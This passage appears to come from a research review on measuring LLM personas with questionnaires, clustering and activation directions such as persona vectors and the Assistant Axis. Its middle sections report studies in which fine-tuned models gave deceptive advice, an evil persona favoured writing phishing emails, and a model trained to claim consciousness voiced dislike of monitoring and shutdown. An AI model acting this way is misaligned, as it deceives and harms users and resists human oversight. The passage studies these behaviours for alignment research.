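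A correlation also can't show that an effect is stronger in one direction than the other. Training for honesty-humility lowered narcissism by 0.59 on the researchers' standardised scale, while training for narcissism lowered honesty-humility by only 0.08. Factor analysis combines both effects in a single correlation, so anyone who wants to know the effects of a particular kind of training needs the original table of changes.

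### Why one, five and three factors can all be right

The three studies would contradict each other only if they had counted the same thing.

| Study | Rows | Variables | How the number was chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plisiecki and colleagues | 50 models | 45 questionnaire scores | Focus on the largest component | One component with 47.1% of the variance |
| Contreras | 25 models, 15 runs each | 240 statements | Best of five to nine | Five factors with 31.2% |
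| Hunter and colleagues | 73–89 variants of one model, for three models | 19 behaviour scores | Parallel analysis | Three factors with about half |

Part of the difference is just the level of detail. Suppose that models differ on ten scales, two for each of five traits. Scales for the same trait correlate at 0.7, and all other pairs correlate at 0.4 because of a general tendency. There is then one eigenvalue of 4.9, four of 0.9 and five of 0.3. The Kaiser criterion gives one factor, which explains 49% of the variance. A researcher who notices the drop after the fifth eigenvalue could instead extract five components, which explain 85% of the variance, and rotate them so that each represents one trait. Both descriptions of the data would be correct. Plisiecki and colleagues found further components, and Contreras didn't test whether one factor would have been enough.

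The item pools explain more of the difference. Statements about inner states helped to define the Pinocchio dimension, and Contreras deliberately avoided them, so the dimension had little chance of appearing. Hunter and colleagues had only one trait for claiming sentience, which is too few to form a separate factor, and that trait loaded at 0.54 on the same factor as narcissism. A verbosity factor couldn't appear in their results either, because none of their 19 traits concerned the length of replies.

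The rows also differ. Plisiecki and colleagues, like Contreras, compared separate models in their default state, while Hunter and colleagues examined how each model changed under pressure. Either pattern could exist without the other, as with differences between people and changes within one person.

A fair comparison would hold the models, prompts and method of analysis fixed and change only the items. The same 50 or more models could answer the human questionnaires and Contreras's statements, and take Hunter and colleagues' behavioural tests. The researcher would score all three sets of items the same way, either as single items or as scales of similar length, and use the same rule to choose the number of factors. A second comparison could keep the items fixed and replace the separate models with variants of one model.

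Tucker's congruence coefficient can't compare factors from different item pools, because it requires loadings on the same items. But if the same models are in both analyses, a researcher can correlate their factor scores. For example, models with high scores on the Pinocchio dimension might also have low scores on responsiveness, since agreeing with many statements could produce both results. Both studies tested about a dozen of the same models, so a rough version of this check would need no new data. With so few models, it could detect only a strong relationship.

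### What replication within one item pool can show

High congruence shows that a pattern of loadings is stable when something else changes, and in Contreras's comparison of the two halves, only the runs changed. Suppose each of the 25 models had an arbitrary but fixed answer to every item. A factor analysis of the first half of the runs would find some factors in these arbitrary answers, and the second half would give nearly the same factors because the answers would be nearly the same. The comparison therefore shows that random variation between runs didn't create the factors, but it can't show that 25 other models would have them.

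Dropping one developer's models at a time is a better guide to that, although most of the models remain in every repetition. In their comparison, Hunter and colleagues test whether different models respond the same way to the same prompts and training data. To generalise further, they would need new sample answers, preferably written by different people or models.

A comparison with shuffled data is also necessary because high congruence can arise by chance, as Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found in their audit. Hunter and colleagues made this comparison, but Contreras didn't report one.

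These tests all keep the same items, so they can't reveal a trait that the item pool leaves out, such as a sense of humour. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, raises a similar concern, that new traits defined for models may depend on the tests, tasks and models researchers used to find them. Stable factors aren't necessarily valid either, since Contreras's factors replicated well but barely predicted behaviour.

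The best next test would be for a second team to write its own items about assistant behaviour without seeing Contreras's. Psychologists found the honesty factor in a similar way, by starting again from the dictionaries of other languages.

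## How items and axes move a boundary between personas

A second team with its own test items might find different factors from Contreras's and might disagree about which models resemble each other. This is a problem for anyone who uses a trait-based persona boundary, a rule that counts two stretches of model behaviour as the same persona when their trait scores are close enough. To apply the rule, a researcher chooses the items, turns the answers into scores and picks a measure of distance between two sets of scores. The researcher then sets a threshold for "close enough" or lets a clustering algorithm group the scores.

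*Clustering strategy and method selection* (Hennig, 2015) covers much the same decisions for cluster analysis in general. Hennig argues that no method is best for every purpose, and that changing the variables changes what the clusters mean.

### How the number of items sets the weights

Suppose persona A scores 5 on warmth and 1 on caution, B scores 5 and 4, and C scores 2 and 1. To keep things simple, each persona gives the same answer, after recoding, to every item about a trait. With $n_w$ warmth items and $n_c$ caution items, the squared Euclidean distance between two personas' answers is

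$$d^2 = n_w\,(\text{gap in warmth})^2 + n_c\,(\text{gap in caution})^2$$

| Questionnaire | A to B | A to C |
|---|---|---|
| Four warmth items, one caution item | 9 | 36 |
| One warmth item, four caution items | 36 | 9 |

If the researcher counts two personas as one when the squared distance between them is below 20, A and B are one persona on the first questionnaire and A and C are one persona on the second, even though each persona behaves the same way in both cases.

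Averaging each trait's items before computing the distance makes both squared distances 9, so the number of items no longer matters, but the number of traits still does. If the researcher splits warmth into friendliness and sympathy and scores them separately, the squared distance from A to C rises to 18, while the one from A to B stays at 9.

Traits that vary more have more influence on a distance, as Hennig points out in *Minkowski distances and standardisation for clustering and classification of high dimensional data* (2019). The usual remedy is to divide each score by its trait's standard deviation, but the boundary between two personas then depends on the other personas in the study. Suppose persona A differs from B only by 3 points on caution, and from C only by 3 points on warmth. If warmth has a standard deviation of 1 and caution 1.5, A is 2 units from B and 3 from C after standardising.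 In a set of personas where the two standard deviations are swapped, A is nearer C. Hennig adds that standardising isn't always desirable. If nearly everyone gives a middling answer to an item, the item may be uninformative, and standardising magnifies the small differences that remain.

### What counts as a similar profile

*Some New Measures of Profile Dissimilarity* (Budescu, 1980) divides a profile into its level (the average score), its scatter (how much the scores vary around it) and its shape (the order of the traits by score). Euclidean distance reflects all three, whereas the correlation between two profiles ignores level and scatter. If one persona scores exactly a point higher than another on all five traits, their profiles correlate perfectly, but the Euclidean distance between them is √5 ≈ 2.24. Ignoring this difference makes sense if it comes from a tendency to agree with test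 items, but not if the personas really differ.

The correlation also depends on which end of a trait the researcher calls high. Suppose one persona scores 4, 5, 4, 1 and 4 on extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness, and another scores 5, 4, 5, 2 and 5. Both are outgoing, kind, reliable, calm and curious, and their profiles correlate at 0.81. If the researcher reports emotional stability instead of neuroticism, the fourth scores become 5 and 4, and the correlation falls to −1, while the Euclidean distance stays at 2.24.

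### Thresholds and clusters

A threshold on distance can give inconsistent answers. If personas within 1 point of each other on a trait count as the same, a persona scoring 3 is the same as one scoring 2 and one scoring 4, but those two are different from each other, so the rule doesn't determine how many personas there are.

Clustering avoids this by putting every persona in exactly one group, but whether two personas belong together can then depend on a third. An algorithm that has to make two groups will separate personas scoring 2 and 3 if there are no others. If a third persona scores 5, most algorithms will put 2 and 3 together. The groups also depend on the algorithm. Single linkage compares groups by their closest members, so it can join a long chain of personas whose ends have little in common. Complete linkage compares groups by their most distant members, which keeps each group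 compact but can split a chain that has no gap in it.

A threshold also needs a baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) make this point in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* about an earlier study by Jiang and colleagues, which used a cosine similarity of 0.8 between embeddings as its main threshold for saying that models' responses converge. Responses to the same prompt that express different ideas have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. The threshold looks much stricter when the baseline is responses to unrelated prompts, whose median similarity is about 0.11. Two personas of one assistant probably also share many traits, such as politeness, so a fair baseline uses pairs that differ in persona and little else.

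Most clustering algorithms will produce groups even when the data have none. *On “New” Personality Types*, published by SIOP, a society of workplace psychologists, describes a search for types in the Big Five scores of more than 1.5 million people. The usual criteria indicated 13 clusters, but only four were denser than expected from randomised data. Katahira, Kunisato and colleagues (2020) cast doubt on even those four in a commentary on *A robust data-driven approach identifies four personality types*. They simulated scores with a single lopsided peak and no clusters, and the same procedure fitted seven clusters to them, three of which counted as meaningful. Language models' scores could easily be lopsided in this way, since many models describe themselves favourably and the scale stops at 5.

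### What a change of axes leaves alone

Even with the items fixed, the researcher can still rotate the factors. Let $f$ and $g$ be two personas' factor scores. An orthogonal rotation $T$ turns them into $T'f$ and $T'g$, and the squared distance between them is

$$(f-g)'\,TT'\,(f-g) = (f-g)'(f-g)$$

because $TT'$ is the identity matrix. A threshold on Euclidean distance therefore gives the same verdicts after the rotation, and an algorithm that uses only these distances gives the same clusters, provided the researcher keeps all the factors.

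Rotating the axes can change which personas a cut-off on a named trait separates. For example, two personas might score (1, 1) and (1, −1) on extraversion and agreeableness, in standard deviations from the average. A rule that divides personas at an extraversion score of 0.5 puts both in the same group. After a 45-degree rotation to the general factor and the contrast, their scores are (1.41, 0) and (0, 1.41). The same cut-off on the first axis now separates them, although they are still 2 units apart.

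The protection also depends on how the researcher computes the scores. If each trait score is the average of the items that load most strongly on that trait's factor, a rotation can move items from one trait to another, which changes the scores and the distances.

Oblique factors cause a different problem. Suppose the researcher replaces agreeableness with outgoing warmth, which correlates with extraversion at 0.5, as in the earlier example. On the original axes, the persona at (1, 1) was 2 units from both (1, −1) and (−1, 1). On the new axes, it is 1.73 units from the persona originally at (1, −1) and 2.24 from the one originally at (−1, 1), because a difference in extraversion now counts on both axes.

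Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. For two sets of scores $x$ and $y$ it is

$$d_M = \sqrt{(x-y)'\,S^{-1}(x-y)}$$

where $S$ is the table of variances and covariances. *High dimensionality* (2019) explains it as ordinary Euclidean distance after a standardisation that also removes the correlations between variables. With outgoing warmth as the second axis, it makes both distances 2 again.

The table shows which measures stay the same under each change, if the factor scores have an average of zero and the researcher recalculates $S$ each time.

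| Change | Euclidean | Cosine | Correlation between profiles | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal rotation of all factors | Same | Same | Can change | Same |
| Reversing one factor | Same | Same | Can change | Same |
| Rescaling one factor | Can change | Can change | Can change | Same |
| Switching to oblique factors | Can change | Can change | Can change | Same |
| Dropping a factor | Can change | Can change | Can change | Can change |

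No distance measure can detect a difference along a factor that has been dropped. If the researcher keeps five factors and honesty is the sixth, two personas that differ only in honesty become identical. The choice of axes then matters even for Euclidean distance, because it determines what gets dropped. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are 0 apart if the researcher drops the second axis before the 45-degree turn, but 1.41 apart if the researcher drops it afterwards.

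Many researchers cluster on only the largest principal components. *Tandem clustering with invariant coordinate selection* (2022) cites a warning that this can hide the clusters, because the groups may not separate along those components. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, the first two components explained only 25% to 41% of the variance, and it took 60 to 110 components to reach 90%.

Mahalanobis distance has its own drawbacks. Hennig notes that it weights variables by their correlations and not by their meaning. It can also magnify noise when applied to single items. If four warmth items all correlate at 0.8, the eigenvalues of their correlation matrix are 3.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The three small dimensions mostly reflect quirks of wording, but a squared difference along any of them counts 17 times as much as an equally large one along the dimension the items share.

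It can't supply missing items either. If one persona flatters users and another corrects them, but the test asks only about warmth and caution and both give the same answers, every distance between them is zero.

### Six models on one tree

Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025), in *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models*, drew boundaries of this kind between six models by grouping them by their Big Five profiles. The models, which had 7 to 13 billion parameters, took the BFI-2 at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. One fixed prompt told each model to answer as if it were a human taking a personality test.

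For the grouping they used Euclidean distance and Ward's method, which starts with each model on its own and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger adds least to the squared distances within groups. The result is a dendrogram, a tree in which similar models join early. Gemma and Mistral formed one cluster. Llama stood next to StripedHyena, and MythoMax stood between the Gemma–Mistral cluster and Qwen. These groups depend on at least six choices:

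| Decision | What they did | An alternative that could change the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Items | BFI-2, 12 items per trait | Add items about honesty or refusals |
| Prompt | Answer as a human | Answer as an AI assistant |
| Temperature | 21 settings from 0 to 2 | Use only settings up to 0.5, where answers were more stable |
| Scores | Five traits, no mention of standardising | Standardise the traits |
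| Distance | Euclidean | Correlation between profiles |
| Grouping | Ward's method | Single or complete linkage |

Temperature is a concern because extraversion rose with it (a correlation of 0.50) and neuroticism fell (−0.59). Neuroticism also contributes to the distances, although it is the only trait on which the models did not differ significantly. Mahalanobis distance would not help with so few models, because if the researcher estimates $S$ from six profiles of five traits, every pair of models is exactly the same distance apart.

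Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou also misread the tree when they call Qwen and StripedHyena the most dissimilar pair because the two stand at opposite ends of it. The height at which two models' branches join shows how dissimilar they are. *Fast Parallel Algorithms for Euclidean Minimum Spanning Tree and Hierarchical Spatial Clustering* (2021) notes that the branches below a join have no fixed order. A tree of six models has five joins, so it has 2⁵ = 32 equally correct left-to-right orders.

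They suggest that architecture helps explain the groups, but acknowledge that their analysis isn't causal. The models also differ in training data and developer, and six models are too few to separate these influences. The name of the method also leaves some doubt about the procedure because, according to *Ward's Hierarchical Clustering Method* (2011), two algorithms share that name. They give different results from the same distances, and only one minimises Ward's criterion.

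Other studies grouped models differently. *MindShift* (2025) used a clinical questionnaire, the MMPI-2, and a mapping method called t-SNE. Models from the same family tended to group together, and instruction-tuned models were separate from their base versions. Shao and colleagues also used Ward's method, but gave each model's pattern of unanswered items as much weight as its scores, so two models with the same scores can be separated if they decline different questions. Their two Claude models were the closest pair, while the profiles of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite were clearly different. Each study used different models, items and methods, so nobody can say which choice accounts for the disagreement.

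### How to test a boundary

A researcher can start by running the same persona repeatedly, with reworded prompts and reordered questions, and measuring how far apart the runs are. If 95% of those runs lie within 0.8 points of each other, 0.8 is a reasonable threshold to try. The researcher should then report how many pairs of different personas also fall within that threshold. Shao and colleagues compared whole models in a similar way. Distances between runs of one model were much smaller than distances between models, and a classifier identified the model behind a held-out run about 84% of the time. Personas of a single model may be harder to tell apart.

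The researcher can next change the items by scoring the personas on random halves of the questionnaire, varying the number of items per trait, and repeating everything with a questionnaire by another author. The adjusted Rand index measures how well two groupings of the same personas agree. It is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) uses it to check whether simulated respondents fall into the same groups as the real people they imitate. In a small set, moving one persona can lower the index sharply. If six personas form two groups of three and one persona changes groups, the index drops to 0.32.

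The distance, the clustering method and the axes need the same treatment. For a rule with cut-offs on named traits, the researcher should try several rotations, including unusual ones such as Peabody and Goldberg's evaluation axis, and count how many pairs change from "same" to "different". The test is too easy to pass if the methods are alike. Hennig points out that agreement between Ward's method and k-means is not very informative, because the two have similar aims.

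Stable groups can still be arbitrary. In Hennig's example, an algorithm forced to make two groups will divide points spread evenly over a long rectangle in almost the same place every time, although no gap separates them. The researcher should run the whole procedure on simulated scores that have no clusters but are as lopsided and correlated as the real ones. If the procedure finds equally distinct groups there, the boundary isn't evidence of separate personas, though it may be a convenient place to divide a continuum.

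Finally, the researcher should choose in advance some behaviours that are outside the questionnaire and were not used to draw the boundary, such as whether the model corrects a user's mistake. The researcher should then check whether these behaviours differ more between the groups than within them.

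## Whether traits can tell one persona from another

The boundaries in the last section all came from what models wrote. Researchers can also score a trait from a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes each piece of text. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) use such evidence in *Where is the Mind?* to make a detailed case for telling personas apart by their traits.

They ask which of a language model's processes and outputs belong to the same mind, supposing that it has one. Someone who doubts that it does can still use most of their argument to decide whether two stretches of behaviour come from the same persona. The argument has four premises:

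1. A persona is a stable profile of dispositions that an observer can recognise again and interpret as a character with fairly coherent beliefs, values and traits.
2. Some directions in a model's activations correspond to traits, and the model's position along them shapes its behaviour in almost every context.
3. Together these directions form a space with few dimensions.
4. The space contains stable regions, each of which corresponds to a persona.

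If these four premises are true, two stretches of behaviour come from the same persona when the model is in the same region during both. The first premise is a definition, and it is narrower than everyday usage because it excludes characters that a model plays only superficially. The other three are empirical hypotheses, with less evidence for each successive one.

### Trait directions inside a model

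To find a direction for a trait such as sycophancy, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, prompted a model to show the trait and then to suppress it. They recorded its activations both times and took the difference between the averages:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{shown}} - \bar h_{\text{suppressed}}$$

This difference is a persona vector, $v$. The projection of the model's current activation $h$ onto $v$ is a trait score. Like a questionnaire score, it is a weighted sum, but of activations instead of answers. Researchers can also steer the model by adding a multiple of $v$ to $h$ while it is writing. Chen and colleagues extracted seven persona vectors, including ones for evil, sycophancy and humour, from two small open models.

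Much of the evidence that these directions matter across contexts comes from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour far beyond that task. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to express anti-human views and give deceptive advice on topics unrelated to code. A control model trained on secure code did not. Dunefsky and Cohan trained a model to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files, and the model then chose Hitler when asked whom it would invite to dinner.

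Beckmann and Butlin argue that training on code can't have taught a model whom to invite to dinner. The model must already have been able to give such answers, and the training moved it along a direction that made them more likely. Several teams have since found such directions and produced or suppressed misaligned answers by steering along them. Steering works best in a narrow band of middle layers and has almost no effect in late ones. That fits the idea that the direction influences which computations the model makes next, rather than just changing the wording of a finished answer.

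A persona may change the model's internal activations as well as its choice of answer. Gilg and colleagues found a direction in these activations that tracks how much the model prefers a task. In the default assistant, this direction is strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email, but in an evil persona it is strongly active for phishing.

So the second premise is well supported for the trait of evil, which researchers have studied most. It is less clear whether a direction for patience or tidiness would have equally broad effects. Chen and colleagues also found that several directions shifted together during training, so the directions are not independent.

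### A map made from 275 roles

Beckmann and Butlin acknowledge that they rely mainly on one study for the third premise. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped the characters that three open models can play. They drew up a list of 275 roles with the help of Claude Sonnet 4, from "analyst" to "ghost", with five system prompts for each. The model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role.

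Another language model judged how fully each answer expressed the role, and the researchers discarded those that didn't. They then averaged the activations for each role, keeping answers in which the model still identified as an AI separate from those in which it didn't. A principal component analysis of the resulting 377 to 463 averages per model gave these results:

| Model | Components needed for 70% of the variance | First component | Second component |
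|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 4 | From bohemian and trickster to engineer and analyst | From informal to systematic |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8 | From bohemian and wanderer to evaluator and examiner | From collective to individual |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19 | From ghost and hermit to interpreter and tutor | From collective to individual |

For every pair of models, the roles' positions on the first component correlated at more than 0.92. On the second component, the correlation was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama, but no more than 0.61 between either of them and Gemma. The models differed even more on the third component.

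When the models answered as themselves, their average activation lay almost at one end of the first component, near roles such as evaluator and consultant. It lay nearer the middle of the other leading components. Lu and colleagues therefore interpret the first component as similarity to the default Assistant. For most of their experiments, they used a closely related direction called the Assistant Axis, which is the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average over the fully played roles.

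The number of components is small compared with the more than 4,000 dimensions of Gemma's activations, partly because a role's average leaves out most of the variation between its answers. In ordinary Assistant replies, the components accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variance in activations. Lu and colleagues suggest that much of the rest reflects the content and syntax of the reply.

They also found nearly identical components in Gemma's base version, which hasn't had the training that turns a model into an assistant. This suggests the dimensions come from the original training text. But the researchers gave the base model answers the assistant version had written, so some of the agreement may reflect the shared text.

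### How far the list of roles acts as an item pool

If the averages were a questionnaire dataset, the roles would be its rows and the numbers in an activation its columns. The list of roles is therefore closer to a set of respondents than to an item pool. This gives the method an advantage over a questionnaire, because the columns come from the model rather than from a test author, who can leave a trait out altogether.

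The choice of rows still affects which dimensions look large. Suppose that a share $q$ of the roles are fantastical characters, and that they lie a distance $d$ from the other roles along some direction. The gap between the two groups adds

$$q(1-q)\,d^2$$

to the variance along that direction. With 10% fantastical characters this is $0.09d^2$, and with 50% it is $0.25d^2$. A researcher could nearly triple the contribution of this gap by adding ghosts and leviathans to the list, without changing the model. A list made up entirely of office jobs might not produce an Assistant-like first component at all.

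The agreement between the three models isn't conclusive, because they all received the same roles, prompts and questions. Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 traits in place of the roles. The first component again separated traits expected of the Assistant, such as "conscientious" and "calm", from traits like "flippant" and "bitter". This is better evidence, although Claude Sonnet 4, itself an assistant, helped to write both lists.

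This trait component also looks a lot like Peabody and Goldberg's evaluation axis, which runs from undesirable to desirable. Developers want their assistants to have desirable traits, so it will be hard to tell whether the component measures similarity to the Assistant or just good character.

Other lists have produced different structures. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) reports that trait directions in Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct have two dominant axes, one social and one intellectual, which match the structure of human ratings. In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) used about 2,000 personas, including 500 literary characters, and estimated that the space has between 15 and 23 dimensions in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. This is compatible with Gemma's four components, because those are the number needed to explain 70% of the variance, while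 Xu, Xu and Wu estimated how many independent ways nearby personas can differ. Depending on the measure, "low-dimensional" could therefore mean four dimensions or twenty.

The choice of layer seems to matter less. In two small models, *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) found that personas kept roughly the same order along the main components from layer to layer, with average rank correlations of about 0.70 to 0.85.

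### Whether the map has regions

A space can have few dimensions and still be smooth, with no natural boundaries between personas, so Beckmann and Butlin need the fourth premise. They suggest that models tend to settle into certain regions, which they call basins of attraction, and resist leaving them.

They propose three such regions, one for the Assistant, one for the evil persona, and one for a persona they call Aura. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed that name for an apparently conscious entity that people write to him about after long conversations with a chatbot.

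#### The evil persona and Aura

The argument for an evil region is that quite different kinds of training seem to lead to it. Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice and on extreme sports, and the resulting directions were highly correlated. Ududec and colleagues found that a model was hard to steer back once a conversation had made it evil.

*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) found no single evil direction in Qwen2.5. The direction varied with the training data, and the part shared across datasets was modest. Directions from financial and sports data were among the least alike. These results are compatible with several evil personas, though there may still be one region that models reach from different directions.

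Beckmann and Butlin, in their discussion of Aura, cite an experiment by Chua and colleagues, who trained a model on 600 short question-and-answer pairs in which it claimed to be conscious. The model then also expressed a dislike of monitoring and shutdown and a desire for autonomy. Lu and colleagues produced similar behaviour through conversation alone. As a simulated user pressed Qwen about its inner experience, Qwen moved steadily away from the Assistant end of the axis and began to encourage the user's delusions.

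They could prevent this with a method called activation capping. If $v$ is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is the lowest position they allow, the new activation is

$$h - v\,\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

The cap raises any activation below $\tau$ to $\tau$ and leaves the others unchanged. With the cap, Qwen stopped encouraging the delusions. The axis therefore has some influence on Aura-like behaviour, but the same result could occur if a model drifted gradually along the axis without entering a distinct second region.

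#### How firmly the Assistant stays in place

Beckmann and Butlin are most confident about the Assistant region, because a model seems to leave it only under pressure from the conversation. Lu and colleagues, however, describe the same models as only loosely tethered to the Assistant. In their simulated conversations, models stayed near the Assistant end while helping with code or writing, but drifted away when a user talked about emotional problems or asked philosophical questions about AI, even though no one was trying to break the persona.

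The content of the latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mainly on the latest message and much less on its previous position. If so, clusters on the map could simply reflect what users ask about, such as code or their feelings. The evidence isn't conclusive, though, because conversations usually stay on one topic, so the latest message also contains a lot of information about the earlier ones.

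#### Two small experiments

In one of two experiments on Qwen 3 32B with the Aura conversation, Beckmann and Butlin capped the activations only while the model was writing. Its replies stayed near the Assistant end of the axis, but while it was reading the user's messages, its position was almost the same as without the cap. They infer that the model uses the axis to represent the user at those moments. If so, averaging trait scores over a whole conversation would mix the persona's traits with the user's.

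The other experiment tested whether a persona carries over from earlier replies. When a model writes, it uses numbers it stored while processing the earlier text. Beckmann and Butlin shifted these numbers toward the Assistant by about 15%, in 16 of the layers and only for the model's own past words. They didn't change the text of the conversation.

They then asked the model ten times who it was. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a "language model" every time with it. On twelve other questions, the edit lowered its average score from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 (fully Assistant) to 9 (fully Aura).

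This is good evidence that, at least in this conversation, the model's later persona depends on its earlier state as well as on the latest message. It doesn't show that there are separate regions, because the researchers report only one size of edit, and that edit would also have had an effect on a smooth slope. They could repeat the experiment with edits of 3%, 6%, 9% and so on. If there are two regions, the effect of small edits should fade as the conversation continues, and a slightly larger edit should move the model into the other region permanently. On a smooth slope, each increase would move the model a little further.

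#### Deep personas and shallow roles

A model can also play characters such as Charles Darwin or Voldemort. Beckmann and Butlin treat most of these roles as shallow profiles on top of a persona, because they don't want a separate region for every character. For example, an Assistant playing Voldemort refuses harmful requests, whereas a model that has taken on Voldemort more deeply does not.

The distinction is plausible, but it creates two problems for the rest of the argument. The two Voldemorts would probably get similar scores on a questionnaire about manner, even though only one of them is dangerous. The map behind the third premise also consists of characters that models were prompted to play, and many of these may not be personas in this stricter sense.

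### What steering can show that questionnaires can't

We can't use correlations between answers to choose between one set of factor axes and a rotated set, but we might be able to use an experiment that acts on a single axis, and steering seems to be one. Lu and colleagues tested steering on models they had told to adopt a harmful persona before making a harmful request. The models gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time with the persona and at most 4.5% of the time without it. Capping activations along the Assistant Axis cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests of ability.

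No questionnaire study can offer evidence like this, because a questionnaire score only summarises answers, and nobody can change the score to see what happens to the model. This evidence also partly addresses the worry about the list of roles. A badly chosen list could produce a large component that has no effect on behaviour, but the Assistant Axis clearly does affect behaviour.

But steering is less precise about axes than it seems. Suppose that some behaviour depends on a direction $w$, and a researcher steers by an amount $\alpha$ along $v$, where both have length 1. The behaviour then changes in proportion to

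$$\alpha\,\langle v, w\rangle$$

which is $\alpha$ times the cosine of the angle between them. If $v$ is 45 degrees off, steering still has 71% of the full effect, and the researcher can make up the rest by steering harder. Lu and colleagues have a real example of this. At the middle layer, the cosine similarity between the Assistant Axis and the first component was only guaranteed to exceed 0.71, so the two could be almost 45 degrees apart in some models, yet interventions along either worked equally well.

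A researcher who favours one axis over its neighbours would have to show that steering along it changes one trait without changing the others. The vectors that Chen and colleagues found don't look that selective, and neither is the Assistant Axis at its far end. When steered strongly away from the Assistant, Llama and Gemma became mystical and poetic, while Qwen often claimed to be a person, in one case an economist born in São Paulo. So distance from the Assistant doesn't identify a particular persona. For example, an angel and a demon are about equally far from it, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

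Closeness in activation space does not guarantee similar behaviour either. Xu and colleagues compared a persona with one that behaved similarly and one that behaved very differently, and checked which was closer in activation space. In Llama, the similar persona was closer 62% of the time by Euclidean distance, 64% by Mahalanobis distance, and 68% by a distance measured along paths through well-populated parts of the space, compared with 50% by chance. These results are modest for an easy test, since the dissimilar persona had to be at least three times as far away in behaviour as the similar one. Even with the best of these distances, any boundary drawn in this space would often put personas that behave differently on the same side.

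### Boundaries that are vague

The Assistant and Aura could still be two personas without a sharp line between them, just as two neighbouring mountains can be. If models spend a lot of time in two areas and pass quickly through the space between, the boundary is vague but real. If they are equally likely to be anywhere along the way, a researcher can still draw a boundary for convenience, but another researcher could draw it elsewhere.

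Defining a region by where models settle also helps with the choice of axes. Beckmann and Butlin describe a region as a set of ranges along persona vectors. Taken literally, this sets cut-offs on named traits, and rotating the axes would move those cut-offs. The places where models settle don't depend on the axes a researcher uses to describe them, though a researcher who leaves out the dimension that separates them could still fail to tell them apart.

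In *The Artificial Self*, Douglas and colleagues think that the landscape of identities an AI can adopt probably has many such resting places (local minima and fixed points). This is a reasonable expectation for a complicated system, but it has not yet been confirmed.

How a model reaches a profile may also matter. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) compare gradual drift with a sudden jailbreak. If a character changes a little with each message, they count it as one character throughout, just as a child and the adult she becomes are one person. If a single prompt changes everything at once, they think a new character may have replaced the old one. A rule that compares only the trait scores at the beginning and end would treat both cases alike.

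### Two conversations with one profile

Suppose two people are talking to the same model in separate conversations, and its trait scores are identical in both. If traits alone distinguish personas, both people are talking to the same persona. Philosophers disagree about whether they are also talking to the same individual.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to a virtual entity bound to a conversation's thread of memory. On this view the two people are talking to two entities. His reasons have little to do with traits. He wants the entity to be whatever processes the user's words and persists through the conversation. No single machine fits, because one conversation can run on hardware in several cities. The abstract model doesn't fit either, because it doesn't change as a conversation goes on.

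Beckmann and Butlin take three other answers seriously. On the virtual instance view, an individual is one model running in one conversation. The instance-persona view divides that conversation into separate individuals whenever the model enters a new region. On the model-persona view, an individual is the set of mechanisms in a model that produce a given persona, wherever it appears. The table shows how many individuals or characters there are on each view in three cases.

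| View | Two conversations, one model, same profile | One conversation drifts into another region | A service switches models midway, same profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thread (Chalmers) | Two | One | One |
| Virtual instance | Two | One | Two |
| Instance-persona | Two | Two | Two |
| Model-persona | One | Two | Two |
| Character in a conversation (Keeling and Street) | Probably two | One, if the drift is gradual | One, if the new model can continue the character |
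| Trait profile alone | One | Two | One |

None of the other views gives the same three answers as the trait profile alone. The model-persona view comes close, and it has intuitive appeal. If a user loses an account and later elicits Aura from the same model, it seems natural to say that the user has found Aura again. But the view also implies that one individual can hold contradictory beliefs, because two users may have told it opposite things. Beckmann and Butlin reply that this is no stranger than a person believing different things at different times. But a person's later beliefs normally develop out of earlier ones, whereas nothing passes between the two conversations.

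Cases of drift raise the opposite difficulty. After a brain injury, Phineas Gage's personality changed so much that people who knew him said he was no longer Gage, but most of us would still say that he survived. A model that drifts into Aura keeps access to everything it processed as the Assistant, and Beckmann and Butlin concede that this counts against dividing the conversation. They suggest that a supporter of the instance-persona view could answer that Gage's body gives us a reason to count one person, and that a language model has nothing comparable. For a model, a coherent set of dispositions might therefore be a better guide to where one mind stops and another starts. They leave the choice between the two views open.

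One could also say that personas are just personalities, which one individual can lose and two individuals can share. Beckmann and Butlin call this position coherent but say we don't have to accept it. Chalmers writes that entities distinguished by persona would be "less persistent than model instances but more psychologically unified".

#### Characters that exist only in conversation

Keeling and Street reject the idea that a character is inside the model. They consider a character a real pattern in a conversation if attributing beliefs and desires to it is the most efficient way to predict what happens there. They compare a chatbot with Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in a film. Two people on the island would have no reason to agree about what Wilson wants, because nothing the ball does could correct their guesses. A chatbot's character replies, so two users can test their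 guesses about it and come to agree.

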